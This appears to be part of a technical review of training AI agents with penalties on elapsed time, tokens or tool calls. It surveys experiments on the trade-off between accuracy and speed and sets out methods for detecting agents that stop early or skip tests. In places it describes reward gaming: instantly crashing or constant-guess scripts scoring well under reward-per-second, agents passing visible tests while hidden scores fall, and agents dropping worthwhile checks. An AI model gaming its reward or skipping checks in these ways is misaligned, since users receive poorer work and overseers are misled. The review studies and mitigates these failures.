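Some published experiments vary the weight and report the effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell least in systems that learn which components to run. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes LAMaS, which coordinates several language-model agents and trains the part that selects among them. As the latency weight rose from 0 to 0.05, the time on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 35.62 to 11.29 seconds, while accuracy changed by at most 2.0%. *LAMaS* (2026), another paper on the system, mentions an accuracy floor, a target level of accuracy that the developer sets for training. This floor may partly explain why accuracy held up so well.

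*COLLATOR* (2026), which also trains the coordination of several agents, varies a weight on tokens. Doubling the weight from 0.75 to 1.5 cut token use by 30 to 33% and changed accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. Doubling it again cut token use further but lowered accuracy more, much as in the table of stopping times above.

Training a model to shorten its own reasoning carries more risk. *ExpThink* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and varied the reward for answers that were correct but too long. At a reward of 0, the same as for a wrong answer, the model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 7.92%, compared with 28.8% at the default reward of 0.5. Raising the reward to 0.7 improved accuracy on most benchmarks by another 2 to 7 points but made responses more than 50% longer.

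*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found that as its length penalty became weaker, responses lengthened steadily, but performance rose only up to a point and then levelled off. The best weight is near the start of that plateau, because weakening the penalty further reduces speed without improving accuracy. The paper uses a weight of 0.33. At 1.0, shortening dominated the training and the model improved little over its starting point.

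Most of these experiments count tokens, and those on LAMaS and *COLLATOR* train a coordinator, which chooses among components instead of deciding how long to think. A team training an agent on elapsed time will probably see a similar pattern but will need to measure its own trade-off between accuracy and time. The most detailed attempt to measure this in seconds did not find a smooth trade-off.

### The Stanford pacing experiment

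Singh's *Interoception* tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to take longer when its time budget is larger. Singh trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. Searching for longer improves the chance of finding a solution. Training used the simulated clock and the budgets of 1 to 40 seconds described earlier, and the model received regular messages showing how much time it had left. It could write for up to about 72 simulated seconds.

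Most training runs lasted 200 updates, but the runs with correctness alone and with multiplication lasted 500. Singh then tested every model on the same 498 new problems. Accuracy is the share of problems solved, whether or not the answer arrived within the budget. Pacing is the correlation between the budget and the model's answer time. A value near 1 means answer times rose in step with the budget, and a value near 0 means the two were unrelated.

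| Reward in training | Accuracy | Problems answered | Correlation of time and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.15 | 100% | 0.79 |
| Correctness only | 0.55 | 58% | −0.01 |
| Correctness × hyperbolic term | 0.41 | 78% | 0.16 |
| Correctness + 0.10 × hyperbolic term | 0.39 | 52% | −0.09 |
| Correctness + 0.15 × hyperbolic term | 0.50 | 58% | −0.06 |
| Correctness + 0.30 × hyperbolic term | 0.17 | 100% | 0.90 |
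| Correctness + 0.30 × window, early width 0.25 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.92 |
| Correctness + 0.30 × window, early width 0.17 | 0.34 | 96% | −0.19 |
| Correctness + 0.30 × window, early width 0.10 | 0.21 | 100% | 0.88 |
| Two stages: pacing, then correctness | 0.25 to 0.35 | 39 to 79% | −0.04 to 0.03 |

The untrained model paced itself well but solved few problems. Training for correctness alone more than tripled its accuracy, but the trained model took 4.3 times its time budget on average. On one problem with a budget of 9.9 seconds, the untrained model answered after 14.3 seconds and the model trained for correctness after 39.5 seconds.

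No reward produced a model that was both accurate and well paced. With the hyperbolic term added at a weight of 0.10 or 0.15, the model did not keep to the budget. At 0.30 it kept close to the budget, but accuracy dropped to 0.17, barely above the untrained model. Multiplying correctness by the time term raised accuracy to 0.41, but answers took 2.8 times the budget on average. The hyperbolic term penalises such overruns only mildly. Taking twice the budget halves the reward for a correct answer, so the extra time raises the expected reward whenever it more than doubles the chance of being right.

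The two-stage runs started from the well-paced model with weight 0.30 and trained it further on correctness alone, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Singh tried five strengths of this penalty, from 0 to 0.1, and the pacing disappeared at all five.

The models also differed in what they did when they had no solution. The one trained on correctness alone kept searching until it found a solution or ran out of space. It answered only 58% of problems, but about 95% of those answers were right. The model with weight 0.30 answered every problem and got 83% of them wrong, even though multiplying out a proposed solution would show whether it reaches the target.

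Some of the lost accuracy is an unavoidable result of keeping to a budget. A five-second budget leaves room for roughly 140 tokens, and no amount of training could make those as useful as 70 seconds' worth. A fair comparison would use the share of problems each model solved within its budget, which Singh doesn't report. The correlation can't replace that figure, because a model that always took exactly twice its budget would score a perfect 1.

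Singh explains the split by saying that training puts correctness first, but that at a weight of 0.30 the time bonus is large enough to dominate. The figures suggest a different explanation. The time term can't exceed 1, so the model trained with a weight of 0.30 earned at most 0.17 + 0.30 = 0.47 per problem. Under that same reward, the model trained with a weight of 0.15 would have earned at least 0.50 from its accuracy alone. The reward with weight 0.30 therefore favoured the accurate model. Training failed to find that model, probably because keeping to time was easier to learn than solving the puzzles, as the length rule was in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. If so, the weight determined which behaviour the model learned first, and the model then kept that behaviour. More training, or introducing the time term only after accuracy had risen, might have given a different result.

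Chance may also have played a part, because Singh ran each setting only once, with the same random seed. In the window runs, the model paced itself with early widths of 0.25 and 0.10 but not with 0.17. Changing the width in one direction is unlikely to switch pacing off and then on again. As Singh points out, the 0.17 run probably differed by chance. The same could be true of any run in the table, including the one at 0.30, so the experiment doesn't establish a threshold between 0.15 and 0.30.

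The average answer time in that odd run also hid a mixture of fast and slow answers at the shortest budgets. When the budget was about 5 seconds, the middle half of the answers took between 19 and 55 seconds. Plotting every answer time is an easy precaution against reading a trend into such a mixture.

This is a student's course report on one small model, one puzzle and a simulated clock. The student writes that, to their knowledge, it is the first study of reinforcement learning for pacing by wall-clock time, but Ma and colleagues had already trained models on time budgets in seconds with Timely-RL, published in January 2026.

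There is also evidence that the split isn't inevitable. *Engagement Process* rewarded correct answers only if they stayed within a token budget, and compared the resulting model with one trained for correctness alone. At a budget of 1,000 tokens, the model trained for correctness got 78.6% of problems right, but only 28.4% right within the budget. The model trained with the budget got 73.3% right within it. Singh didn't test such a deadline. The comparison with Singh is loose, because *Engagement Process* set its budgets in tokens and used a model twice the size, but it suggests trying a plain deadline before adjusting the weight of a bonus.

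### Charging each second at what it could have earned

A different approach is to calculate the price of a second instead of choosing it. If an agent has a long queue of tasks, a second saved on one task can go to another, so a second is worth whatever the agent would earn with it elsewhere. Tian and Yang (2026) use this idea in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. Their aim is the highest reward per second over the long run, and they train on a relative reward:

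relative reward = reward − ρ × seconds used

where ρ is an estimate of the reward per second that the agent could achieve. The formula is a linear time penalty with ρ as the weight, and ρ changes as training goes on.

Suppose one method scores 0.80 in 10 seconds and another scores 0.90 in 60 seconds. The calculation can start with ρ at 0, so there is no time penalty and the slower method looks better. Its score per second, 0.90 / 60 = 0.015, becomes the new ρ. The slower method then has a relative reward of 0, and the faster one has 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. The faster method is now better, so ρ becomes its score per second, 0.08. With this ρ, the faster method has a relative reward of 0 and the slower one −3.9, so the choice no longer changes. Tian and Yang prove that repeatedly choosing the better method and updating ρ reaches the best possible rate if the estimates are exact, and stays near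 it if they are slightly off.

The penalty per second has to reflect the agent's reward rate across all its work, because comparing two methods by their own rates can favour the wrong one. In one of Tian and Yang's simulations, a slow option yields a reward of 1.80 in 2 seconds and a quick one yields 1.00 in 1 second. The quick option has the higher rate, 1.00 per second against 0.90. But if the agent averages only 0.5 per second overall, the relative reward, which subtracts 0.5 for each second spent, is 0.80 for the slow option and 0.50 for the quick one. The slow option's extra second adds 0.80, more than the 0.5 the agent would earn by spending it elsewhere.

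Estimating ρ is the difficult part. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) calls it the key to average-reward learning when actions vary in length. It also notes that estimating ρ by dividing past reward by past time assumes that rewards and durations stay stable. Both change as an agent learns, so the assumption doesn't hold during training.

Tian and Yang re-estimate the rate, ρ, after every batch of attempts. They fit a joint probability distribution to the reward and the logarithm of the time, each time cutting the weight of evidence from earlier batches to 30% of what it was. They then sample 1,000 batches from this distribution, divide total reward by total time in each, and use the 95th percentile of the results as ρ. A high percentile better reflects the agent's best performance, so it is closer to the rate the theory requires than an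 average over all attempts would be.

When the penalty per second equals the agent's reward rate, ρ, it rises as the agent gets faster. If ρ is 0.08 per second and the task reward can't exceed 1, any step longer than 12.5 seconds incurs a penalty larger than the maximum task reward. The 40-second check from earlier in this section would incur a penalty of 3.2 to gain 0.06. A developer who uses a reward rate should therefore check ρ during training and work out which checks it rules out.

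### Why scripts that crash at once would win

In these experiments, the seconds counted are the run time of the agent's scripts. A script that crashes gets no reward, so its relative reward is −ρ × seconds, which is highest when it crashes immediately. When ρ is the best achievable rate, the best policy has an average relative reward of zero, so an instant crash scores nearly as well as the best policy does on average, and better than most honest attempts.

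The table compares three ways of scoring a crash, with ρ at 0.05 per second and a time limit of 600 seconds. Tian and Yang adopted the third.

| Script | A crash earns 0 and pays for its own time | A crash earns −10 and pays for its own time | A crash earns −10 and pays for the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, scores 0.80 in 20 s | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Works, scores 0.80 in 400 s | −19.20 | −19.20 | −19.20 |
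| Crashes after 0.1 s | −0.005 | −10.005 | −40 |

The flat penalty of −10 isn't enough, because a slow working script can still score below a crash. Counting every failure as having taken the full time limit solves this, since no working script can take longer than that, and the −10 then adds a margin between failures and the slowest working scripts.

The rule doesn't stop an agent from quickly submitting something valid but useless. On 15 of their 22 tasks, Tian and Yang used the competition's own score as the reward, and some of these scores give credit for guessing. For example, the area under the curve, a common measure, is 0.5 for a script that makes the same prediction for every case. If that script runs in 2 seconds, it earns 0.25 per second, while a real model that scores 0.90 in 20 seconds earns 0.045. The published gains suggest that agents didn't come to rely on this shortcut,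 but a developer can remove it by subtracting the score for guessing before dividing by time. The useless script then earns nothing and the real model earns 0.02 per second.

### Results on MLE-Bench and NanoGPT

Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B on 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions, and compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only the score. Under both methods, the agent repeatedly revised its best earlier scripts. They measured the average score of these revisions at equal total run times, with three training runs per task. At the final time budget, the reward-rate agents did 19.2% better on average.

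To get that average, Tian and Yang calculated the relative improvement on each task, dropped the highest and the lowest, and averaged the other 20. The tasks use different measures, and some of them are errors, where lower is better. On one task, identifying who wrote horror stories, the ordinary agent's script took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727, while the reward-rate agent's took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469, a 35% improvement. Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.84 would be a 5% improvement. The average therefore doesn't mean that accuracy rose by 19 percentage points.

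The horror-story script was both faster and better, so in that case speed did not reduce quality. A fast script leaves time for more revisions, which may account for part of the overall gain. The method also changed both the training and the choice of which earlier scripts to revise, basing each on the relative reward, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also provides little evidence about skipped checks, because the agent saw the official score of its previous script with each revision and had less need to test its own work than it would on a real project.

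On NanoGPT, the agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model, which has to reach an error of 3.28 or lower. Tian and Yang report an 85.7% margin over the baseline. This figure compares how far the error fell below 3.28, not training speed or the total reduction in error. For example, if the baseline had ended 0.007 below the target, ending 0.013 below it would count as about 86% better.

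The NanoGPT result is the weaker of the two. It comes from two runs of ten training steps each, and a much stronger model, GPT 5.6 Terra, wrote the code from the agent's suggestions. The baseline reward already included both time and error but gave them different relative weights, so the gain could come from the change in weights alone. Tian and Yang's choice to leave the bonus for reaching the target out of their estimate of ρ is still worth copying, because it kept the bonus from inflating the penalty per second.

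### When reward per second is the right aim

The method that scores 0.80 in 10 seconds is better than the one that scores 0.90 in 60 seconds only if the agent can use the saved time. An agent with an endless queue of similar tasks attempts 360 an hour with the faster method and solves 288, while with the slower method it attempts 60 and solves 54. Reward per second is a sensible aim in that setting.

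If there is only one task and only its final result counts, the slower method is better, because saving 50 seconds earns no extra reward. The same holds for an agent that tries many scripts and submits the best one at a deadline. Quick scripts let it try more ideas, but near the end a slow script that beats all the others is worth running, even if its reward per second is low.

The harm done by wrong answers can reverse the choice of method even when the queue is endless. If a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −5, the faster method's 288 correct and 72 wrong answers total −72 points an hour, while the slower method's 54 correct and 6 wrong total +24. Scoring wrong answers at zero would give the faster method the higher reward rate, even though it does net harm.

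Many cases lie in between, such as when a person is waiting for a single answer and would like it soon. The two methods differ by 0.10 in accuracy and 50 seconds in time, so the faster one is preferable if the penalty per second is more than 0.002. If a developer thinks users would wait ten seconds for one more percentage point of accuracy, the penalty is 0.001 per second, and the slower method scores higher, 0.84 to 0.79.

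## Testing whether the agent stops early or skips checks

Suppose a team trains a coding agent with a time penalty of 0.001 per second and tries it on 200 new tasks. It averages 70 seconds per task, compared with 120 for an agent trained without the penalty. It gets 152 tasks right instead of 160, and it runs the project's tests in 50% of its runs instead of 90%. The agent has dropped some checks, but those checks may have rarely caught anything, and eight tasks out of 200 is a small difference. To find out what the penalty did, the team has to compare individual runs and make the agent continue from where it stopped.

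### The comparison agent

For comparison, the team can reuse the run that was trained without a time penalty to measure background time pressure, provided it started from the same model and had the same tasks, number of updates and limits on time and length. The untrained model can't replace this run, because training alone can change run times. Agents can also learn to give up early for reasons other than a time penalty. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty of 0.1 for any agent that finishes before making a minimum number of tool calls. The developers tuned that minimum to discourage agents from giving up before verifying the solution.

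Both agents should attempt the same tasks on the same hardware with the same prompt, and the team should grade the results with tests that the agents can't see. An agent that skips a careful check can look fine if the grader only repeats the easy cases. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks. Finished work scored 18 points higher on the examples the agents could test against than on hidden ones, across the tasks where the two scores could be compared.

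### Why 14 against 6 is weak evidence

The fall from 160 to 152 is the net result of 14 tasks lost and 6 gained:

| | Right with the penalty | Wrong with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the penalty | 146 | 14 |
| Wrong without the penalty | 6 | 34 |

The agents agree on 180 tasks, so the evidence of a difference comes from the other 20. If the penalty had no effect on accuracy, each of those 20 would be equally likely to favour either agent, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 8.3 percentage points to a gain of 0.3, so the team can't rule out a serious loss or no loss at all.

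Two runs of the same agent could also disagree on about 20 tasks, if it has an even chance of passing each of 40 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 160. With losses and gains at the same rates as in the example, the team would need roughly 500 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running each task several times would also help. Neither step accounts for randomness in training, since a second agent trained with the same penalty might have kept running its tests.

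### Scoring late answers twice

If the task has a deadline, the team should score every run in two ways. One score counts a late answer as wrong, as a user with a strict deadline would. For the other, the run continues past the deadline until the agent submits, and only correctness counts. If the first score rises and the second falls, the agent has become more punctual but less accurate.

Benchmarks often score runs only under the strict time limit. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives data-science agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds and marks a run that exceeds its limit as a timeout, even if the agent has left a submission file. A developer who wants to know how the time limit affects accuracy should grade that file as well.

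The team also needs to see each answer's correctness and finishing time together, because averages can hide which answers were late. In *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 decided whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, and the system rejected the sample if the answer was late. The model took longest on the samples where its answer was worth most. With a 2.1-second deadline, late answers from its thinking mode would have gained about 0.25 over rejecting the sample if the system had used them, compared with about 0.05 for on-time answers.

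Multiplying the on-time rate by the average value of an answer therefore gave about twice the value that thinking delivered. Barazandeh and colleagues give a formula for the error when all answers are valid:

overestimate = on-time rate × (1 − on-time rate) × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)

Suppose half the answers are on time, with an average value of 0.05, and the late half average 0.35. The overall average is 0.20, so multiplying by the on-time rate predicts 0.10 per task. The system actually delivers 0.025, and the formula gives the difference of 0.075. The laboratory decisions were synthetic and the main result comes from one model, but the arithmetic applies anywhere. On-time answers can also have the higher average value, when the easiest tasks finish first. This is one reason accuracy among on-time answers alone was hard to interpret for the Timely-RL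 model of Ma and colleagues.

### Plotting accuracy against elapsed time

Overall accuracy and average time can't show whether the new agent is more efficient or is faster only because it is less accurate. A plot of how many tasks each agent had finished correctly by each time, from zero to the longest run, helps show this. In the example, the curve for the agent trained with the penalty would probably rise sooner but level off at 152, while the other agent's would continue to 160. Users would prefer the faster agent only if they weren't willing to wait past the time where the curves cross.

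Testing a lower time cap needs no new runs. *AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored its existing attempts under 17 lower caps of up to 9,300 seconds, counting correct answers that came after the cap as failures. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, some lower cap kept at least 99% of the original accuracy, and most of those systems had considerably more time than they needed.

Rescoring shows what would happen if someone cut the agent off without warning. An agent that knows about a shorter limit may plan differently, and then only new runs will do. Cole and colleagues ran six models afresh at seven shorter limits, from 1/128 of each task's full time to half of it. Two of the models changed places:

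| Share of the full time limit | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, score | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, score | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |

A test at an eighth of the time would have put Astra ahead by 5.5 points, but Fable leads by 10.4 at the full time. The ranking of two versions of one agent could easily reverse in the same way, so the team should test at several time limits, including one longer than it expects to use.

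### Counting checks

Tests that the agent ran before its last edit don't check the version it submitted, so the team needs to know when each test ran. The tool log is the best source for this, because it records the commands and their times. For each run, the team can note whether the agent checked its finished work, how long that took and whether it changed anything afterwards.

Some checks, such as recomputing an answer in the reasoning text, leave no clear trace in the log, so teams often use another language model to label them. For *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), researchers read 50 transcripts by hand, defined ten kinds of behaviour and had a model label them. Compared with human labels, about a fifth of the model's labels were wrong (80.5% precision), and it missed a quarter of what people found (75.0% recall). Errors of that size wouldn't produce a fall from 90% to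 50% if they affected both agents equally, but the model may miss more of the faster agent's checks if that agent writes less about what it is doing.

The same work shows why checks and their results should be counted separately. The agents received reports of bugs that were already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. With an ordinary prompt, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of runs and noticed that it was already fixed in 68.0%. When the prompt offered the choice of fixing or abstaining, the share of runs with a reproduction attempt nearly doubled to 81.5%, but the share in which the agent noticed the fix rose by only 13 percentage points, to 81.0%.

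### Making the agent continue

In the example, the agent ran no tests in 100 of its 200 runs. The team can restore each of those runs to the moment before the agent submitted, with the agent's files and full context, and make the agent run the tests and respond to the results. Suppose this turns 12 wrong answers into right ones and 2 right answers into wrong ones.

The net gain of 10 raises the agent's total from 152 to 162. If tests were as likely to break an answer as to repair it, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would arise by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Although it comes from fewer tasks, this is much stronger evidence than 14 against 6 because each run is compared with itself. Everything up to the stopping point is identical, so random differences between two training runs can't affect the result.

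If each forced test takes 40 seconds, including any repair, the 100 tests add 20 seconds to the average over all 200 tasks. The agent then gets 162 tasks right and takes 90 seconds per task on average, while the agent trained without the penalty got 160 right and took 120. The time penalty seems to have taught the agent both to save about 30 seconds per task without a visible loss of accuracy and to skip tests that were worth running.

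Whether the tests were worth running depends on the time penalty. A gain of 0.10 for 40 seconds is 0.0025 per second, which is more than the penalty of 0.001. So the agent is probably stopping too early even by the standard of its own reward, which would mean training has not found the best policy. With a penalty of 0.003, skipping the tests would be the best policy, and the problem would be the reward itself. The 95% margin on the gain is about 7 percentage points, though, so the tests could be worth anywhere from 0.0007 to 0.0043 per second.

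If the forced tests had instead repaired 2 answers and broken 2, the fall in testing from 90% to 50% would look like a sensible way to save time. The agent might have learned to skip tests only when its answer was likely to be correct, and the number of checks alone would have made it look careless.

An agent made to continue after it stops may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the tests. For comparison, the team should also continue each run for the same length of time with a neutral instruction that doesn't mention tests. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that further reasoning sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one, more often than random variation in the generated text would explain. The team should therefore record changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

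*Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) gives an example of early stopping that did almost no harm. A controller cut off a model's reasoning once it rated an intermediate answer acceptable. The researchers then reran all 768 questions without the cut-offs. In all 369 runs that the controller had cut short, the new text matched the original token for token up to the cut-off, so the rest showed what the model would have written if it had continued. Only 2 of the 25 answers that were wrong at the cut-off became right with the full reasoning, and stopping early saved 34% of the time.

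That design suits a system that interrupts a model from outside. An agent that has learned to stop by itself won't continue until someone instructs it to, and the instruction may affect what it does next. Cole and colleagues tried this with 192 finished solutions to two engineering tasks. Agents worked on each solution for one more hour under a neutral instruction and, in a separate run from the same starting point, for an hour under an instruction to validate every change. Under the neutral instruction, 54% of the solutions improved and 25% got worse, although part of that was grading noise, and the average score rose by only half a point. Agents told to validate resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction, but the average score was no better.

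Of the 92 runs that ended worse than they began, 80 had kept or improved their score on the examples the agent could see, so the agents had checked their work against cases that didn't reveal the damage. A forced test that repairs nothing may mean that the answers were sound or that the tests were poor, and the hidden grader is the only way to tell. The agents also began the extra hour with only the finished solution, without the earlier run's context. A team studying premature stopping should restore that context, because an agent that has to rediscover the problem is doing a different task.

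### The missing experiment on elapsed time

No published study appears to have counted an agent's checks before and after training on elapsed time. Both Singh and Ma et al. trained models on budgets in seconds, but they reported accuracy and timing, not the number of checks.

The closest result comes from a toy experiment in *Engagement Process*, where a simple learner with no language model chose among five ways of deliberating, from quick and unreliable to slow and accurate. One version learned as if deliberation took no time. It chose the slowest mode for 94% of tasks, and when tested with a running clock, it missed 79% of deadlines and succeeded on 16% of tasks. The version that learned with the clock running chose the slowest mode for 21% of tasks, missed no deadlines and succeeded on 47% of tasks. Deliberating less was the right choice in this experiment, but the experiment had no step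 comparable to testing a finished answer.

Experiments that penalise tokens or tool calls, or that mention time in the prompt without any training, don't substitute well for the missing experiment, which would train agents with a penalty on elapsed time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured how agents spent their time under short and long time budgets, and found that running tools took 54 to 73% of it for every model. A penalty on tokens would barely reduce that share of the time.

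### Training with a token budget

The most careful comparison of this kind is in *Engagement Process*, which tested token budgets on hard mathematics problems. It trained three copies of Qwen3-8B for 90 updates and paired each budget with a matching phrase in the prompt, from a demand for an immediate answer to an assurance that there was plenty of time.

The time-aware copy earned its all-or-nothing reward only for correct answers within the budget. The other two earned their reward for any correct answer, and differed only in the longest response allowed during training, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. The 8,000-token copy is the fairest comparison because the time-aware copy had the same cap. In the final test on 1,000 problems, about 250 at each budget, all three could write up to 32,768 tokens, so the researchers could check whether answers that went over budget were correct.

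| Budget | Time-aware: right in budget | Time-aware: right at any length | Time-aware: average tokens | Correctness only: right in budget | Correctness only: right at any length | Correctness only: average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73.3% | 76.5% | 472 | 28.4% | 78.6% | 1,892 |
| 2,000 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 522 | 55.7% | 77.2% | 1,755 |
| 4,000 | 75.5% | 76.3% | 1,028 | 69.6% | 79.4% | 2,444 |
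| 8,000 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 1,124 | 79.5% | 81.1% | 2,413 |

The columns for correctness only show the copy capped at 8,000 tokens. The paper is inconsistent about the time-aware model's lengths. Its main text gives 421 tokens for the smallest budget and 1,409 for the largest.

Which model scores higher depends on whether late answers count. Across the four budgets, the time-aware model got about 741 of the 1,000 problems right within budget, while the model trained for correctness got 587. When late answers also counted, the time-aware model got 751 right and the other got 791. Training with the all-or-nothing reward therefore led to 154 more correct answers within budget but 40 fewer overall. That loss of four percentage points is slightly more than chance in the choice of problems would readily explain, but the researchers trained each model only once.

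The training cap alone had some effect. The copy capped at 16,000 tokens solved only 3.7% of problems within a budget of 1,000 tokens, compared with 28.4% for the copy capped at 8,000, although the two were almost equally accurate when answers of any length counted. A team that shortens its training cap when it adds a time penalty will therefore attribute some of the cap's effect to the penalty.

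The time-aware model also wrote short answers when it didn't need to, using less than a fifth of an 8,000-token budget even though its reward gave no credit for unused tokens. It was probably following habits it had learned on tight budgets. At the 8,000-token budget, its accuracy was 2.8 points below the other model's, well within the margin of error. *Engagement Process* doesn't report what kind of text the model left out, and nobody made it continue from where it stopped, so the omitted text could have been padding, checks or both.

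### Penalising tool calls

In the Stanford course project *Learning When to Use Tools*, Srinivasan raised the penalty for a tool call in steps and recorded which calls the agent stopped making. The agent was a network with about 6,000 parameters, not a language model. In a small, artificial environment, it faced arithmetic and look-up tasks and could think, call a calculator, look up a fact or answer. Without the right tools, its answer had a 0.9 probability of being right on easy tasks, 0.5 on medium ones and 0.1 on hard ones. With them, it was nearly always right. A third of the tasks needed both tools.

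| Penalty per call | Calls on easy tasks | Calls on medium tasks | Calls on hard tasks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 98.2% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 97.5% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 92.5% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 72.7% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.5% |

The agent dropped calls on easy tasks before medium ones, and on medium tasks before hard ones, roughly as the stopping rule from the previous section predicts. At a penalty of 0.30 per call, a medium task that needs one call is still worthwhile because the call adds 0.5, but one that needs two is not, because the combined penalty is 0.60. If the agent gave up only on the two-call tasks, it would average 0.67 calls on medium tasks, and it averaged 0.71. In this simple setting, the agent's behaviour was very close to the best policy for its reward, so the lost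 accuracy resulted from the penalty and not from faulty training.

At a penalty of 0.10, overall accuracy dropped by only 2.3 points, but accuracy on easy tasks dropped from 99.5% to 93.2%, while accuracy on hard tasks did not drop. At 0.50, accuracy on hard tasks was down to 67.2%. A team testing its own agent should split its results by difficulty, because overall accuracy doesn't show which tasks were affected.

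Srinivasan finds that a penalty of 0.10 worked best, but the score used to judge the agents also deducted 0.1 per tool call, so the agent trained with the same penalty was likely to score highest. Srinivasan also tried a bonus of 0.1 for each useful call. The agent learned to repeat such calls and made 8.1 per task where about one was enough. Its accuracy was 98%, slightly lower than without the bonus, so making many tool calls doesn't prove that an agent worked carefully.

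These calls mostly produced the answer rather than testing one the agent already had. Their price and benefits were also fixed, whereas a real agent has to guess how long its tests will take and what they will find.

### Rechecking under length penalties

Researchers who train reasoning models to write less have sometimes counted signs of self-checking, and their results don't agree well. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) classified the behaviours in a model's reasoning as training shortened it. The share of backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning, fell from over 30% to just above 10%, while verification stayed about level. This is interpreted in the paper as a sign that the model kept its core reasoning and lost only unnecessary detours.

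*Leash* (2025) instead counted phrases such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate". As the average response shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, these phrases fell from 9.38 per response to 3.62, then settled at 3.69. The rate was about 0.6 per thousand tokens both before and after, so rechecking shrank roughly in proportion to response length. *Leash* describes the change as a loss of excessive self-verification, but the counts can't show whether the lost rechecks were excessive.

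Part of the disagreement comes from labelling. *Leash* treats "recheck" as a sign of verification, while the other paper treats it as a sign of backtracking, so the same effect of a length penalty can be read as fewer checks or as less dithering. Forcing the model to continue after it stops would settle the question better than either count, because it shows which missing rechecks would have changed an answer. Even then, these models were only rereading their own reasoning, so the results may be weak evidence about agents that stop testing their code.

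### Urgent prompts and stated deadlines

Prompts that only mention urgency don't change the model, so they show how existing models react to being told that time is short, not what they would learn from a time penalty. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all models wrote less when the prompt was urgent, and their accuracy on two easy question sets hardly changed. On the harder GPQA questions, five of six models did better, with relative gains of up to 12.2%.

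*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models could lose accuracy when asked to hurry in the middle of their reasoning. Easy tasks were again unaffected. On hard mathematics and programming tasks, some models "panicked" and stopped reasoning almost at once, using less than 1% of the space they had left. In the worst case, stopping early accounted for 80% of the lost accuracy. The two experiments may differ because an urgent sentence at the start is easier to plan around than one that arrives halfway. Both tested models that reason without tools.

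*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested urgency on tasks where an agent's tools withheld the evidence it needed to justify acting. Urgency did not increase the number of cases in which agents acted anyway. That number fell from 23 to 18 of 43 for a DeepSeek agent and from 20 to 18 for a GLM agent, and stayed at 23 of 42 for a Qwen agent. Neither drop is distinguishable from chance. More worryingly, the agents acted without the evidence in about half the cases even when there was no urgency.

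The form of a time reminder can matter as much as the time itself. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiating under a time limit reached more agreements when every turn included a short reminder to act with urgency than when every turn gave the seconds remaining. An agent that ignores a countdown may therefore still respond to an instruction to hurry.

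A stated, enforced deadline is a stronger test than an urgent phrase and gives the clearest evidence of premature stopping. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same tasks and tools and changed only the time limit. With eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Yet no run reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. On the aircraft task, the median run with a four-hour limit stopped after 1.1 hours.

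The transcripts suggest that the limit had this effect because Opus looked up its deadline in its first few steps and planned around it. The aircraft task allowed twelve test flights. Opus used them all under either limit, but took a median of 51 minutes to do so with a four-hour limit and 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit. It submitted soon after the last flight because it had none left to check further changes. Counting checks would therefore have shown no difference between the limits, although the longer one left more time for work between flights.

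Other models behaved differently. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours on the aircraft task whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen, and its score didn't change. A team therefore has to measure the effect of a stated limit for each agent. If it shortens the limit in the prompt and adds a time penalty at the same time, it won't know which change made its agent stop sooner.

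## Correcting a reward that trades accuracy for speed

If forced tests show that an agent has been skipping worthwhile checks, the developer can lower the time penalty and train again, which works if the penalty was too high. In the example with 200 tasks, however, the skipped tests were worth running even at the existing penalty, so the developer should look at how training turns the reward into updates, because group normalisation can make a small penalty act like a large one.

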